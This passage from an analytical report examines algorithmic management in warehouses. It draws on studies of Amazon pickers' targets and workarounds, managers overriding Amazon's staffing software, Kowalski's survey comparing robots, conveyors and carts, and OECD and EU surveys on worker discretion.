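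An employer could combine all three arrangements. A picker would choose from a menu, refuse the whole menu when something was wrong with it, and give a short reason. Designers would use the reasons to improve later menus. None of these experiments compared the arrangements directly. A warehouse could compare them by switching arrangements each week in random order and recording output, refusals and strain. If pickers' responses vary as much as in the invented example above, the warehouse would need about 100 pickers to measure changes in output to within two percentage points.

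## Observation of warehouses run by task-allocation software

Each of the field experiments changed one feature of a job, such as who chose the next order. On an ordinary day, a picker also has to deal with a target, a stock record that is sometimes wrong and a manager who may not believe her explanation for a slow hour. Researchers who observe warehouses or interview workers can learn how these parts of the job affect one another and what workers do when the parts conflict.

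### From an order to an instruction

Warehouses differ in detail, but the software typically turns a customer's order into an instruction, and then checks on the picker, in eight steps.

1. Release. An order waits in a queue until the software sends it to the warehouse floor, usually working backwards from the time the lorry leaves. A supervisor once decided this by printing a stack of orders for each lorry.
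2. Batching. The software groups orders whose items are close together. If two orders each require a 200-metre walk to the same corner of the building, collecting them in one trip saves nearly 200 metres. Supervisors or pickers used to sort paper slips by eye.
3. Assignment. The software gives the batch to a worker. Supervisors once handed out the work, or pickers took the next list from a pile, as they did at Alibaba before Bai's experiment.
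4. Route. A picker can collect twelve items in about 479 million different sequences, so the software uses a simple rule or a mathematical shortcut to find a good one. Pickers used to plan their own routes.
5. Scan. The picker scans barcodes to confirm that she has taken the right item from the right place. With a paper list she ticked off a line, and nobody minded if she ticked three at once.
6. Timing. The software records how long she took between scans. A supervisor with a stopwatch could time a few items, but not all of them.
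7. Comparison with a target. The software works out her pace and compares it with the required one. Supervisors once relied on a daily count or their own impression of who was slow.
8. Warning or reassignment. The software flags a slow or inactive worker, and it may give her unfinished batch to somebody else. A manager usually still decides whether to warn her.

In many Amazon warehouses, robots bring shelves to a picker who stands in one place, so she has no route to plan. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes one such warehouse, which uses Hercules robots.

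People still shape the first seven steps. Somebody at the company chose the target, how long a pause must last to count as suspicious, and how much a late order matters compared with a long walk. Most of the decisions that pickers and supervisors once made during a shift now follow from settings that other people chose beforehand.

The fifth step makes the next three cheap, because a warehouse has to scan items to know what is in stock, and each scan also records who made it and when. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) quotes an Amazon worker who described a packer's work as "something the computer has to track anyways". An employer that has bought scanners to count its stock can also time every worker at almost no extra cost.

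### How Amazon workers experience the target

Cheon and Erickson's study covers the later steps from the workers' point of view. Cheon followed three online communities run by Amazon warehouse workers for two years. She read them for two or three hours a week in the first year, and for at least twenty hours a week during two later periods of two months each. She also interviewed 16 workers, each from a different warehouse, in 12 US states. They had started as pickers, packers or "stowers" (workers who put goods on the shelves).

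These workers call the number of tasks they complete in an hour their "rate". According to discussions in the online communities, new pickers had to manage over 200 items an hour, or about one every 18 seconds, and in peak season the expected rate was 420, or one in under 9 seconds. One worker said that reaching 99.6% of the rate still counted as underperforming if the manager saw no excuse for it. On a target of 2,000 items in a ten-hour shift, that means falling eight items short.

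The same worker said that break time was included in calculating the rate, so people had to make it up. A picker who took two 15-minute breaks in that ten-hour shift would have to work at about 211 an hour the rest of the time to average 200.

Amazon has denied that its workers have quotas. The US Senate HELP Committee, which investigated injuries in the company's warehouses, called the denial false and said Amazon imposes speed requirements across its network.

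The rate also leaves out much of what makes one task harder than another. A picker who spends an hour on bulky items has a lower rate than one who gets chocolate bars. If a conveyor stops, the workers who depend on it may miss their targets. Some interviewees described scanners that suddenly logged them out. Nearly all of them said that the records often did not match the work they had done.

Some workers had not known that the system was timing them. One wondered in his first week how managers knew his package count. Another learned from her manager that the computer did not track some jobs. These jobs, which workers call "indirect" labour, include restocking stations, delivering empty containers and teaching new staff. They involve few or no scans, so unless somebody enters them by hand, the worker appears to be doing nothing.

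Cheon and Erickson had no access to the buildings and interviewed no managers. They note that partnering with Amazon would have restricted what they could report. Many workers refused to talk to Cheon, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or suspected she worked for Amazon. People who post in such communities may be unusually unhappy, or unusually good at getting round the rules. Most of the fieldwork took place between 2020 and 2022, partly during the pandemic, and the targets may have changed since.

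One clear description is enough to show that a fault or workaround existed, and the evidence is stronger when several workers describe the same mechanism. Sixteen interviews give little evidence of how common it is. Even if Cheon had picked her interviewees at random, there would be a 5% chance that none of them had done something that 17% of all workers do.

### Managers who correct the record

In the last step, managers decided whether to accept the software's record. Workers called a long gap between scans "time off task". When the gap reached about three to five minutes, a manager might come over and ask what had happened. The manager could clear the record if he accepted the explanation, or give the worker a verbal warning and take the matter further if he didn't. One interviewee said that more than two hours of unexplained time led to instant dismissal.

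One worker's scanner recorded an hour of her work as a break. She said she got the record corrected because she had a decent relationship with management, and she thought others might not be so lucky. Cheon and Erickson call the manager a "context prober" because he looks into the circumstances behind a number without needing to understand how the software produced it.

In earlier research on warehouses, which Cheon and Erickson discuss, Craig Gent found that managers withdrew from the shop floor when algorithms took over and lost authority as a result. The Amazon interviewees, by contrast, felt subordinate to both the software and the manager. They found the manager, not the software, hard to predict. They could appeal to the manager, but they had no right to a particular answer.

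In 2022 Reuters' *Amazon issued 13,000 disciplinary notices at single U.S. warehouse* reported Amazon's reply that the notices did not accurately reflect its current policies. Amazon said that since 2021 it had averaged time off task over a longer period before approaching an employee, though it didn't say how much longer. It also acknowledged that some managers had wrongly disciplined workers instead of coaching them. A longer averaging period would protect a worker who spent five minutes clearing a jam, but it would help less if a conveyor broke down for half the morning.

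Managers can also change the records for their own benefit. They have targets too, including throughput per hour, which is the volume of goods divided by the hours worked. One worker said that managers edited people's activity records to "hide hours" and so avoid a poor figure. For example, if a department handles 10,000 packages in 100 hours, its throughput is 100 an hour. If the manager records ten of those hours under another activity, the figure rises to about 111 without anyone working faster.

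Supervisors can end up managing by numbers even when they would rather not. One interviewee sometimes worked as a process assistant, helping to run the picking. She tried to vary people's days, but when volumes were high she would send someone to pick for ten hours and forget even to say hello, although she had worked under the software herself and knew how it felt. This suggests that a considerate supervisor does little to protect workers if the targets leave her no time to think about them.

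### Tricks and work games

The workers described a variety of "tricks" for raising their rate or getting a little more rest:

| Trick | How it works | What the worker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picking | Log out when the items on a route are too spread out, wait five minutes while the software gives the route to somebody else, then log back in | Probably a better route |
| Scanning first | Scan one book and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten copies on the shelf together | A faster recorded time |
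| Virtual picking | Print the barcodes for an item and its location, and scan them at the cart | A higher rate with fewer trips |
| Pausing the clock | Open a menu on the workstation's screen before going to the toilet | Time that doesn't count as a gap between scans |
| Holding back a scan | Prepare two items before a break, scan one as it starts and the other on returning | A slightly longer break |
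| Covering for a friend | Stow one item at a neighbour's station while she is away | No time off task on her record |

Workers devised cherry-picking themselves as a way to refuse tasks. Five minutes is a long wait, since a picker with a target of 200 items an hour would normally collect about 17 in that time. Pickers would hardly bother unless some routes were much worse than others or the time logged out didn't count against them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a picker who knows this trick has some real authority over her next task but no formal authority. She keeps that real authority for as long as her employer doesn't know about the trick or doesn't mind it.

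A refusal button from the employer would work better for everyone. The picker wouldn't have to stand around for five minutes, and the designers could find out which routes people refuse and stop the same colleague from repeatedly getting them. With the pickers' own workaround, the unwanted route goes to whoever is next, who may not know the trick.

Some of the other tricks save effort, while others improve only the record of the work. A stower who puts ten books on a shelf in one movement saves effort compared with the prescribed sequence of scanning and placing each one separately, but if she miscounts, the stock record will be wrong. Opening a menu during a toilet break saves no labour, though it prevents an argument about whether she was working. An employer who sees only the improved rates can't tell these cases apart, and may raise the target because of a gain that never happened.

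Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks as "work games", an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy. He took a job in a factory that paid a bonus for output above a quota, and found that the workers, himself included, became absorbed in trying to beat the quota. The game made dull work bearable and gave them a sense of control. It also raised the company's output, and nobody could play it without accepting the quota. Burawoy concluded that control of the shop floor rested on consent rather than fear.

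This explains why people might find such ingenious ways to raise a rate they consider unfair. It also explains why Amazon might tolerate some of the tricks. Cheon and Erickson think the company is unlikely to act against them because a worker who tries to raise her rate has accepted that the rate matters.

The comparison has limits. Burawoy's colleagues were playing for a bonus, while the Amazon workers risked a warning or their jobs. The woman who described virtual picking said she used many tricks because she was concerned about her rate, which sounds more like fear than consent. And a worker who extends her break by a minute is not pursuing output, even if she enjoys getting around the scanner.

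The tricks also don't change the rules. Cheon and Erickson found little evidence of collective action, although workers shared methods online. Most interviewees rarely exchanged advice in person, because they worked at separate stations and had little time to talk. Cheon and Erickson suggest that individual targets encourage individual solutions, and that Amazon's opposition to unions may be another reason. But Gent found a small group of workers who coordinated slowdowns, so software does not make joint resistance impossible.

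People in indirect jobs have fewer of these options. When the computer doesn't track their work, they have no scans to reorder and have to deal with the manager directly. Tricks are also risky. One interviewee had friends who were fired immediately when managers caught them sitting in the break room while clocked in.

### Warehouses in Belgium, Poland and the UK

Amazon is an extreme case, so evidence from other companies is useful. *Humans in Digitalised Logistics* (Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a three-year project in three areas with many warehouses: Limburg in Belgium, western Poland, and West and South Yorkshire in the UK. The supporting partners included logistics companies, an employers' association and several trade unions, two of which represented workers at Amazon in Poland.

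The warehouses used different combinations of technology, from handheld scanners and headsets to robots and exoskeletons, but Zanoni and colleagues found extensive evidence of deskilling across them. Workers had less autonomy and their work had become less meaningful. Systems that assign tasks through a screen or headset also let managers monitor performance closely, which increased stress. Because the instructions came from a device, workers had less reason to speak to each other, which left some isolated.

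The main benefit was that robots and conveyors made physically demanding tasks lighter. A worker with a bad back may reasonably value that more than the right to choose her next order. But the lighter jobs were often faster and more repetitive, so whether a worker is physically better off after a year depends on how her employer uses the time the machine saves. If a robot saves her two kilometres of walking and she spends that time reaching to a shelf several hundred more times, she has less strain from walking but more from reaching.

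Zanoni and colleagues connect the software with the way warehouses hire. Many of the workers were on temporary or agency contracts, with changing hours, wages just above the legal minimum and almost no training. Software makes this kind of hiring easier because employers can use it to find people at short notice, instruct them and check their work. An employer who already relies on temporary staff also has a good reason to buy software that workers can follow without experience. Researchers can't easily tell which came first by observing warehouses that already have both.

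The result does not seem to suit employers very well either. The report describes high turnover, unfilled vacancies and persistent labour shortages. Designing a job so that anyone can do it may leave few people wanting to stay in it. Low pay and insecure contracts would also drive people away, so the lack of discretion can't be the only cause.

In most cases the companies chose, bought and configured the technology with little or no involvement from workers or their representatives. Zanoni and colleagues want employers to negotiate the algorithms with workers' representatives, including what data the software uses and what it does with them. They also argue that the same technology could fit jobs to individuals, remove language barriers and make schedules more stable. The project did not test these recommendations by changing how the warehouses worked. The Norwegian weapons factory in Noble's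 history, where the union's data shop steward examined new systems, is at least a precedent for such negotiation.

### Amazon's staffing software

So far the people with the least authority have been pickers, packers and stowers. In 2026 Amazon's managers were in a similar position. Business Insider published two reports, in June and July, on internal documents it had obtained about software that decides where in a warehouse people should work.

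AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026) summarises the June report on Full Facility Load Balancing, a system that forecasts package volume, recalculates staffing needs about every three minutes and recommends moving people between roles. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) adds that the pilot focused on loading packages into outbound carts. Amazon hoped to bring the system to all its robot-equipped fulfilment centres in North America that year.

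The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the savings seem to come mainly from paying for fewer hours. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

The software recalculates every three minutes, or 200 times in a ten-hour shift. A manager who properly checked each update would do little else. Managers are therefore in the position of the supervisor in Aghion and Tirole's model, who has the right to decide but seldom has the information needed to use it. Many of Amazon's managers, however, ignored the software rather than approve its recommendations without checking them.

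*亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the fullest account of the July report and describes two further systems. DOPLERS calculates staffing plans, and Right Link Station automatically records when people in support roles sign in. Amazon first offered this software as an aid to managers. Later the company began to treat managers' own judgement as an obstacle, to track their changes more closely, and to test automatic controls that enforced the plan.

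Internal messages show managers asking engineers to turn these controls off. Soon after the first test of enforcement, one manager wrote that he wanted it off immediately and would explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to suspend it. Other managers wanted the leaders of each warehouse to be able to turn it off themselves.

Their reasons were fairly specific:

- The software overreacted when the flow of packages dropped briefly, and recommended fewer people than the area really needed.
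- It moved workers away from areas where the work was urgent.
- It did not let managers reassign people who had nothing to do.
- While the different systems were synchronising, workers temporarily could not receive a new task.
- One manager said that automatic staffing changes left packages circulating round the building when workers should have dealt with them the first time.
- It did not know what individual workers were good at.

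Some invented numbers illustrate the first complaint. Suppose a worker needs three minutes to walk to another area and sign in, and three more to return. Moving her gains 54 minutes of work if the lull lasts an hour, but nothing if it lasts six minutes. The software therefore has to predict how long a lull will last as well as detect that one has begun, and a manager who knows that a lorry has just arrived may predict it better.

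On the last complaint, Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a manager who asked whether the software understood that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, is "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and weighs less than 100 pounds. The managers in Peru's environmental agency had a similar advantage over an algorithm, because they knew which analysts to trust with a hard case. But a manager who judges people by age and size will sometimes be wrong about them. Software that treats Henry and Henrietta as interchangeable does not discriminate against her on those grounds, though it may assign her a job that hurts her.

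Some managers also wanted to keep more people in their area to protect its productivity. Taking two people from a department that can just about manage without them may be right for the whole building, but the manager who loses them has to explain the lower output. He therefore has an incentive to refuse even when he knows the software is right.

Amazon acknowledged in its documents that some warehouses assigned too many people to an area, exploited loopholes in the system and hid hours by editing time records. A worker interviewed by Cheon and Erickson had described the same editing of time records. A worker's interview and a company's files rarely describe the same workaround, and the agreement makes it much more credible that managers do this, at least in some places.

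Hidden hours could also make the staffing software less accurate. If it relied on edited records showing that a department could handle 10,000 packages in 90 hours, when the work really took 100, it would recommend too few people, and the manager would have even more reason to override it. Right Link Station may partly be an answer to this problem, since it automatically records the kind of support work that managers used to enter by hand.

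### Whether overrides spoil the results

Amazon drew a different lesson from the managers' resistance. It argued in one document that good recommendations are necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits weaken even the best model unless the system enforces the plan. In another, it argued that without enforcement, nobody can really tell how accurate the algorithm is.

The roadmap therefore included limits on how far managers could depart from the software's advice. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that the roadmap also aimed to reduce manual interventions in staffing. The article quotes one planning document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

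The argument about measurement is partly right. Suppose the software recommends 100 moves and managers accept 60. Amazon can see how those 60 turned out, but not what would have happened with the 40 that managers rejected. If the managers are good judges, they rejected the worst moves, and the 60 make the software look better than it is. If they are mostly protecting their own departments, they may have rejected some of the best moves, and the 60 make it look worse.

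If Amazon enforced all 100 moves, it would learn what happens when warehouses follow the software's plan, but it would have no comparison to show how much the managers' overrides had helped or hurt. The car-parts retailer in Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment avoided this problem by following its merchants' overrides only in randomly chosen stores. Amazon could similarly enforce the plan during randomly chosen shifts and let managers decide in the rest. Managers would still need to be able to stop a dangerous move, and the company would need a count of everyone's hours that nobody could edit.

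Such a trial might well show that the software is better overall. It might also show that managers make better decisions at certain times, such as the half hour before the last lorry leaves, and Amazon could then let them decide at those times. By contrast, a target for reducing manual interventions measures only how often managers obey the software. The company could meet it immediately by removing the override button, even if packages were handled worse as a result.

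Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July report was wrong. It said it was testing the technology at a small number of US sites to help managers adjust staffing as volumes changed. It also said that managers still made the final decisions and that the software only gave them better information. The company said the messages came from a few managers in a channel for constructive feedback, and the quoted plans came from an early document that did not reflect how the system currently worked. It said the problems were neither widespread nor continuing.

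The objection is partly fair. People use a feedback channel to report faults, so the messages show what kinds of fault occurred but not how often. A pilot is also the right time to find faults. But the reply doesn't fully address the evidence in the planning documents. A company may leave the final decision to managers today and still intend to take it away from them. The company would also have had little reason to emphasize enforcement so much if hardly anyone was overriding the software.

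Amazon describes its other systems in similar terms. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), an article on Amazon's website, presents Project Eluna as an AI model that helps warehouse operators "make more informed decisions". The staffing case suggests how advice of this kind can turn into instructions. This can happen even if nobody decides at the start to put the software in charge. Managers reject some of its recommendations, and when the expected savings don't appear, the rejections look like the cause.

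Enforcement of the stricter controls on managers is uncertain. The same article announced Blue Jay, a set of coordinated robotic arms that Amazon had stopped using by February 2026. In August, BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* still described the controls as a plan.

If Amazon does enforce the software's decisions, managers will be subordinate to the software, at least in staffing. Shopifreaks points out that they would still have to answer for the results. Under Charles Billings's principle for pilots, that whoever is responsible must be in command, Amazon would have to either leave staffing decisions to the managers or stop holding them responsible for the results.

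Less would change for the workers who have to move. They would have no say in where software sent them, just as they had none when managers decided. But they might move more often, and one of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees already complained that the metrics made no allowance for switching tasks. A worker may be recorded as inactive while she walks to another department and waits for the systems to synchronise. At present she needs a manager to correct the record. If Amazon restricts managers' power to edit records so that they can't hide hours, it will have to give her another way to get mistakes corrected.

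## Surveys of workers and employers

Interviews with 16 Amazon workers can show that software sometimes takes away a picker's choices, but not how often this happens or whether the equipment is the reason. To find that out, researchers need to ask many people who do the same job with different equipment the same questions. Kowalski (2025) came close to this in *Unfulfilled*, surveying 1,506 hourly workers at 16 fulfilment centres (warehouses that ship online orders) belonging to one American retailer, which he calls Sigma.

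### Carts, conveyors and robots

Sigma's centres handled the same products and had the same job roles, but each relied on one of three technologies:

- **Hand-pulled carts** (5 sites, 309 workers). Pickers drag loads that can weigh hundreds of pounds. They control their own pace and route, and have to know where things are.
- **Conveyors** (6 sites, 573 workers). A belt brings boxes to pickers, who each stay in one zone. The belt sets the pace.
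- **Collaborative robots** (5 sites, 624 workers). The robots do the hauling and choose the route. A picker starts and stops the robot, but has to wait for it before she can begin the next task. It also shows her how productive she is in real time.

Kowalski adapted his questions from a questionnaire based on Karasek's demand-control model. To measure decision authority, he asked workers how far they agreed that they could make "a lot of decisions" by themselves and that they had "a lot of say" in their jobs. He measured skill discretion with two more questions, on variety and on learning new things, and asked one question each about support and satisfaction.

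He then estimated an equation of this form for each measure:

answer = a + b₁ × robots + b₂ × conveyors + controls

Here "robots" is 1 for workers at robotic sites and 0 for everyone else, and "conveyors" works the same way. So b₁ is the average gap between workers at robotic sites and workers at cart sites with the same department, wage, length of service, hours, age, gender and ethnicity. Kowalski also adjusted for the survey date and for joint problem-solving committees, which his research team had set up at a randomly chosen half of the sites. He based his margins of error on the 16 buildings because people in one building share managers and equipment, so their answers are not independent.

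These are his estimates, converted back to the scales workers used. An asterisk marks a gap statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure and scale | Robotic sites compared with cart sites | Conveyor sites compared with cart sites |
|---|---|---|
| Decision authority (1–5) | −0.26* | −0.27* |
| Skill discretion (1–5) | −0.24* | −0.26* |
| Support from co-workers (0–5) | −0.24* | −0.17 |
| Support from supervisor (0–5) | −0.18 | −0.17 |
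| Job satisfaction (0–10) | −0.62* | −0.64* |
| Expects to look for a new job (1–5) | +0.32* | +0.22 |

None of the differences between robotic and conveyor sites was significant. Kowalski concludes that Sigma's robots are another means of managerial control, much like the conveyor belt, and are neither liberating nor unusually oppressive.

The gaps are modest. Workers' decision authority scores typically differed from the average for their kind of site by about 0.9 points, more than three times the gap between robots and carts. That gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.43 points. Technology and all the controls together explain less than 6% of the variation in these scores.

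Kowalski's estimates don't support his claim that workers at robotic and conveyor sites face greater demands. Psychological demands were, if anything, slightly lower there than at cart sites, and the differences in physical demands could have been due to chance. In Karasek's terms, the robots seem to make the job more passive without making it more demanding. They may not have raised productivity either, since Kowalski found no significant difference between the technologies in Sigma's productivity standards or in actual productivity.

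### Two kinds of robot and an hour's training

Most of Sigma's robotic sites use two types of robot. Autonomous mobile robots resemble motorised carts, and pickers who work with them can move around the building. Goods-to-person robots bring whole shelves to a picker who stays at a small workstation.

Conditions were worse with the robots that bring shelves to workers. These workers reported less support (by 0.20 points from supervisors and 0.34 from co-workers), less job security and more physical strain. Their satisfaction was almost a point lower on the ten-point scale, although that difference falls just short of statistical significance. Decision authority differed by only 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. Standing in one spot all day seems to make the job worse but to have little effect on how much say people feel they have. This comparison covers only five sites, so the exact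 figures are not very reliable.

A Sigma employee who wrote training materials told the researchers that pickers could start working with the robots after an hour of instruction, while the other methods took several weeks. This is one person's estimate, and pickers who can start after an hour may still be slow for a month, but it fits Braverman's account of deskilling.

If the estimate is right, conveyor work takes far longer to learn than robot work, yet workers reported about the same skill discretion with both. The survey questions cover variety and learning in the current job, so they can miss how much a newcomer must learn before starting.

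### Whether the robots are the cause

Sigma's senior leaders chose the robotic sites rather than assigning them at random. Managers gave Kowalski various explanations for the choices, including the age of the building, the volume of orders and staffing levels. If the leaders tended to pick sites where jobs were already worse, comparing those sites with others would make older problems look like effects of the robots.

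Kowalski made several checks:

- The technology had no significant relationship with the size of the building or the number of workers. With 16 buildings, though, such a test would detect only a large difference.
- Only 34% of the workers at robotic sites had been there before the robots. When he left them out, his conclusions held. Those who had been there before the robots and those who came afterwards also reported similar decision authority, so the gap isn't just nostalgia among people who remember the carts.
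- At robotic sites, people who used the robots directly reported less decision authority and skill discretion than colleagues in other roles. This remained true when he compared people only with others in the same building, which removes the influence of a generally strict or generally lenient site manager.

The last check is the most convincing, but it compares different jobs. In any warehouse, pickers might have less say than workers such as support staff. Kowalski found no such gap at cart sites, which supports his argument. However, he tested whether each gap differed from zero and did not report whether the gaps differed from one another.

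The second check accounts for differences in the kind of people who worked at each site, but not for differences between the sites themselves. A poor local labour market or a bad building layout could give both newcomers and veterans less say. Nobody surveyed the sites before the robots arrived, so this possibility can't be ruled out. People who hated the robots may also have left before the survey, in which case the true effect is larger than the estimate.

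The result for satisfaction is less secure than the one for decision authority. Before any adjustment, workers at robotic sites were slightly more satisfied than those at cart sites (6.94 against 6.84). Adjusting only for the survey date and the committees turns this into a deficit of 0.41 points, and the other controls increase it to 0.62. The two measures of support change sign in the same way. The adjustments may well be right, but they depend on only a few buildings. The gap in decision authority changes little, from 0.21 points before adjustment to 0.26 after.

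Sigma's robots, as Sigma used them, therefore probably gave pickers somewhat less say than carts did. A retailer about to install robots could test this properly by surveying all its sites first and then randomly choosing which ones get the robots early.

### What managers say about the software

Kowalski's study covers one company, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of the managers in the United States said their firms had at least one of 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

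These figures are high partly because the definition is broad enough to include software that allocates shifts or records working time, with or without AI. In the European countries, 69% of firms had software that instructs workers, but only 35% had software that evaluates them. In the United States, more than three-quarters of managers said their firms used ten or more of the 15 tools.

Of the managers who used the software, 60% said it improved their decisions, which the OECD attributes to more information, faster decisions and more autonomy for the managers themselves. Managers also reported that it often made their own jobs more satisfying (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*).

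Even so, nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the software had at least one concern about it. The most common was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision (28%), followed by concerns that they couldn't follow the software's logic and that it didn't adequately protect workers' health (27% each). A manager who can't follow the logic of a recommendation will find it hard to tell when to reject it, so he has gained less authority than he may think.

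Almost two-thirds of firms also said they consulted workers or their representatives. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that these consultations were mainly with managers. TUAC has a stake in the argument, but its objection matters because consulting a manager about software that directs pickers gives the pickers no say.

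### Why workers report less of it

Surveys of workers find much lower rates:

| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Managers in four European countries (OECD) | Their firm has software that instructs workers | 69% |
| European workers, 2022 | Digital devices automatically allocate their tasks, working time or shifts | 30.5% |
| EU employees, 2024 | A computer program allocates their tasks | 18% |

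The second row comes from *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026), which analysed telephone interviews with 27,242 people. The third comes from Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026). According to Euronews (2025), a study for the European Commission that used another measure found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces automate decisions that managers used to make.

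Much of the difference arises because managers report on whole firms, while workers report on their own jobs. Suppose 69 of 100 equal-sized firms have software that instructs workers, but it directs only 26% of the staff in each of those firms. Then 69% of managers and 18% of workers will report it, and both figures will be accurate. The wording also matters, since software that sets shifts counts in the second row but not in the third.

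Workers may also not know what the software does. Some of the Amazon workers in Cheon and Erickson's study had not realised that it was timing them. Managers know what their firm bought but see its effects on other people only indirectly. *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* (Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier research for using managers and safety representatives as stand-ins for the workers whose health was being studied.

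Managers and workers are describing different jobs when they report how much autonomy they have. Software that tracks every picker's pace gives a manager information he never had, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, information gives a boss real authority. The picker loses some of her authority because she used to be the only one who knew how long an aisle took. A manager who reports more autonomy and a picker who reports less could therefore both be describing the same software accurately. Amazon's managers had a different experience in 2026 because the company's staffing software had begun to make decisions for them.

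### Which software goes with less discretion

The most direct evidence on workers' discretion comes from a survey that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre carried out in all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025. *The Algorithmic Workplace*, a Social Europe article by researchers who ran the survey, reports a sample of 70,316 people.

Using these data, Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani (2026), in *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe*, found that people under algorithmic management generally had less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. The link with lower discretion was strongest for software that directs how people carry out a task and how fast they work, as the scanner design does. *Algoritmen som chef* (2024), a Swedish study published by the think tank FEPS, found that warehouse workers felt less autonomous the more an algorithm controlled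 their work.

All of this evidence is correlational, and employers may find it easiest to install such software in jobs that never allowed much discretion. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), which uses the same EU survey, found the harmful associations almost entirely in Central and Eastern Europe. In Western countries, job quality was generally no better or worse under algorithmic management. The paper attributes the difference to labour market institutions, which fits the Kongsberg case, where a strong union won machinists better terms with the same machines. But countries also differ in their industries and in the jobs that employers choose to automate.

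Health surveys rank the software differently. Eurofound found that automated task allocation had the weakest link with job strain, and that performance monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and well-being. Müller and colleagues likewise found that monitoring was associated with all five health problems they examined, and task allocation with only two. These findings don't justify letting software assign all the work, because Müller and colleagues adjusted for lack of autonomy. If task allocation harms health by reducing autonomy, the adjustment removes that part of the harm from the estimate. Losing discretion may also matter to workers who are healthy.

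### What workers want from AI that assists, decides or directs

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, asked what workers need from AI systems they already use. They interviewed 16 people in American healthcare, finance and management, and found AI in three roles:

| Role of the AI | Example | What workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant: the worker decides | Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist | Ways to check its suggestions against their own expertise |
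| Arbiter: the AI decides and the worker explains | Software that approves or refuses loans | Reasons and alternatives to give the customer |
| Manager: the AI directs the work | Software that schedules a restaurant or shop crew | Ways to inspect, challenge and discuss its patterns over time |

The same request for an explanation can therefore call for different designs. A radiologist wants to know whether to believe a particular mark on a scan. A warehouse picker who is assigned items through a scanner has little use for the reason behind any one item. She would gain more from a monthly record showing whether she gets more heavy orders than her colleagues, and from someone with the power to change how orders are assigned.

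Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases in which workers still answer for decisions that the AI now makes. A bank employee who has to defend a refusal she did not make is in this position. Some of the managers the OECD surveyed who don't know who answers for a wrong decision may be too. Billings thought responsibility should come with command, which these workers lack.

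With 16 interviews, the study can identify needs but can't show how common they are. All the assistants were in healthcare and all the arbiters in finance, so some of the differences between the two roles may come from the field rather than from what the AI does. Larger studies measure people's wishes more systematically. Lee and colleagues describe a five-level scale, running from full automation to essential human control, that Shao and colleagues created and applied to 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Such ratings record how much control people would like, which may differ greatly from how much their employer gives them.

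### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of authority

In Kowalski's data, job satisfaction was a poor guide to workers' authority, though it is probably what an employer would ask about if a staff survey had room for only one question. Before adjustment, workers at robotic sites had less say than workers at cart sites but were slightly more satisfied. Satisfaction differed by nearly a point between the two kinds of robot, while decision authority barely differed.

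Satisfaction also depends on pay, colleagues and back pain. A picker may be happier when a robot takes over the hauling, even if she can no longer choose her route, and in the laboratory people were happier following a robot than leading it. Turnover distorts the figure further, because the least satisfied workers leave and are no longer surveyed.

Asking directly about authority is better, but workers' answers depend on what they compare their job with. At Sigma, the average score for decision authority was above the midpoint even at robotic and conveyor sites. A picker from a stricter warehouse may feel she has "a lot of say" because she can choose when to go to the toilet. The phrase "a lot of decisions" also doesn't specify which decisions. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research on autonomy at work, argues that software affects people's control over their time, methods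 and judgement unevenly. A single average can hide a gain in control over time and a loss of control over methods and judgement.

Such questions also cannot distinguish formal authority from real authority. A picker who can choose among three equally bad orders may report having plenty of choice. An Amazon picker who logs out to avoid a bad route may also report having some say, although her employer never gave her any.

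It would help to ask more specific questions, such as whether a worker was able to refuse a task during her last shift, whether she did, and what happened next. Researchers could then compare the answers with the software's records of refusals and changed assignments. If a picker says she is free to refuse but the records show no refusals in six months, she may have had no objection to any order, or she may have learned not to try. Researchers would have to ask her which.

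## Accident investigations where people and automation disagreed

Unlike surveys of pickers, a flight recorder stores what the pilot commanded, what the computers commanded and how the aircraft moved. After a crash, investigators can often work out whether the pilots or the computers had real authority at each second, and they may learn from a voice recording what the pilots thought was happening.

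### Limits a pilot can and cannot push through

Airbus and Boeing disagree about what should happen when a pilot asks for something that the software classifies as dangerous.

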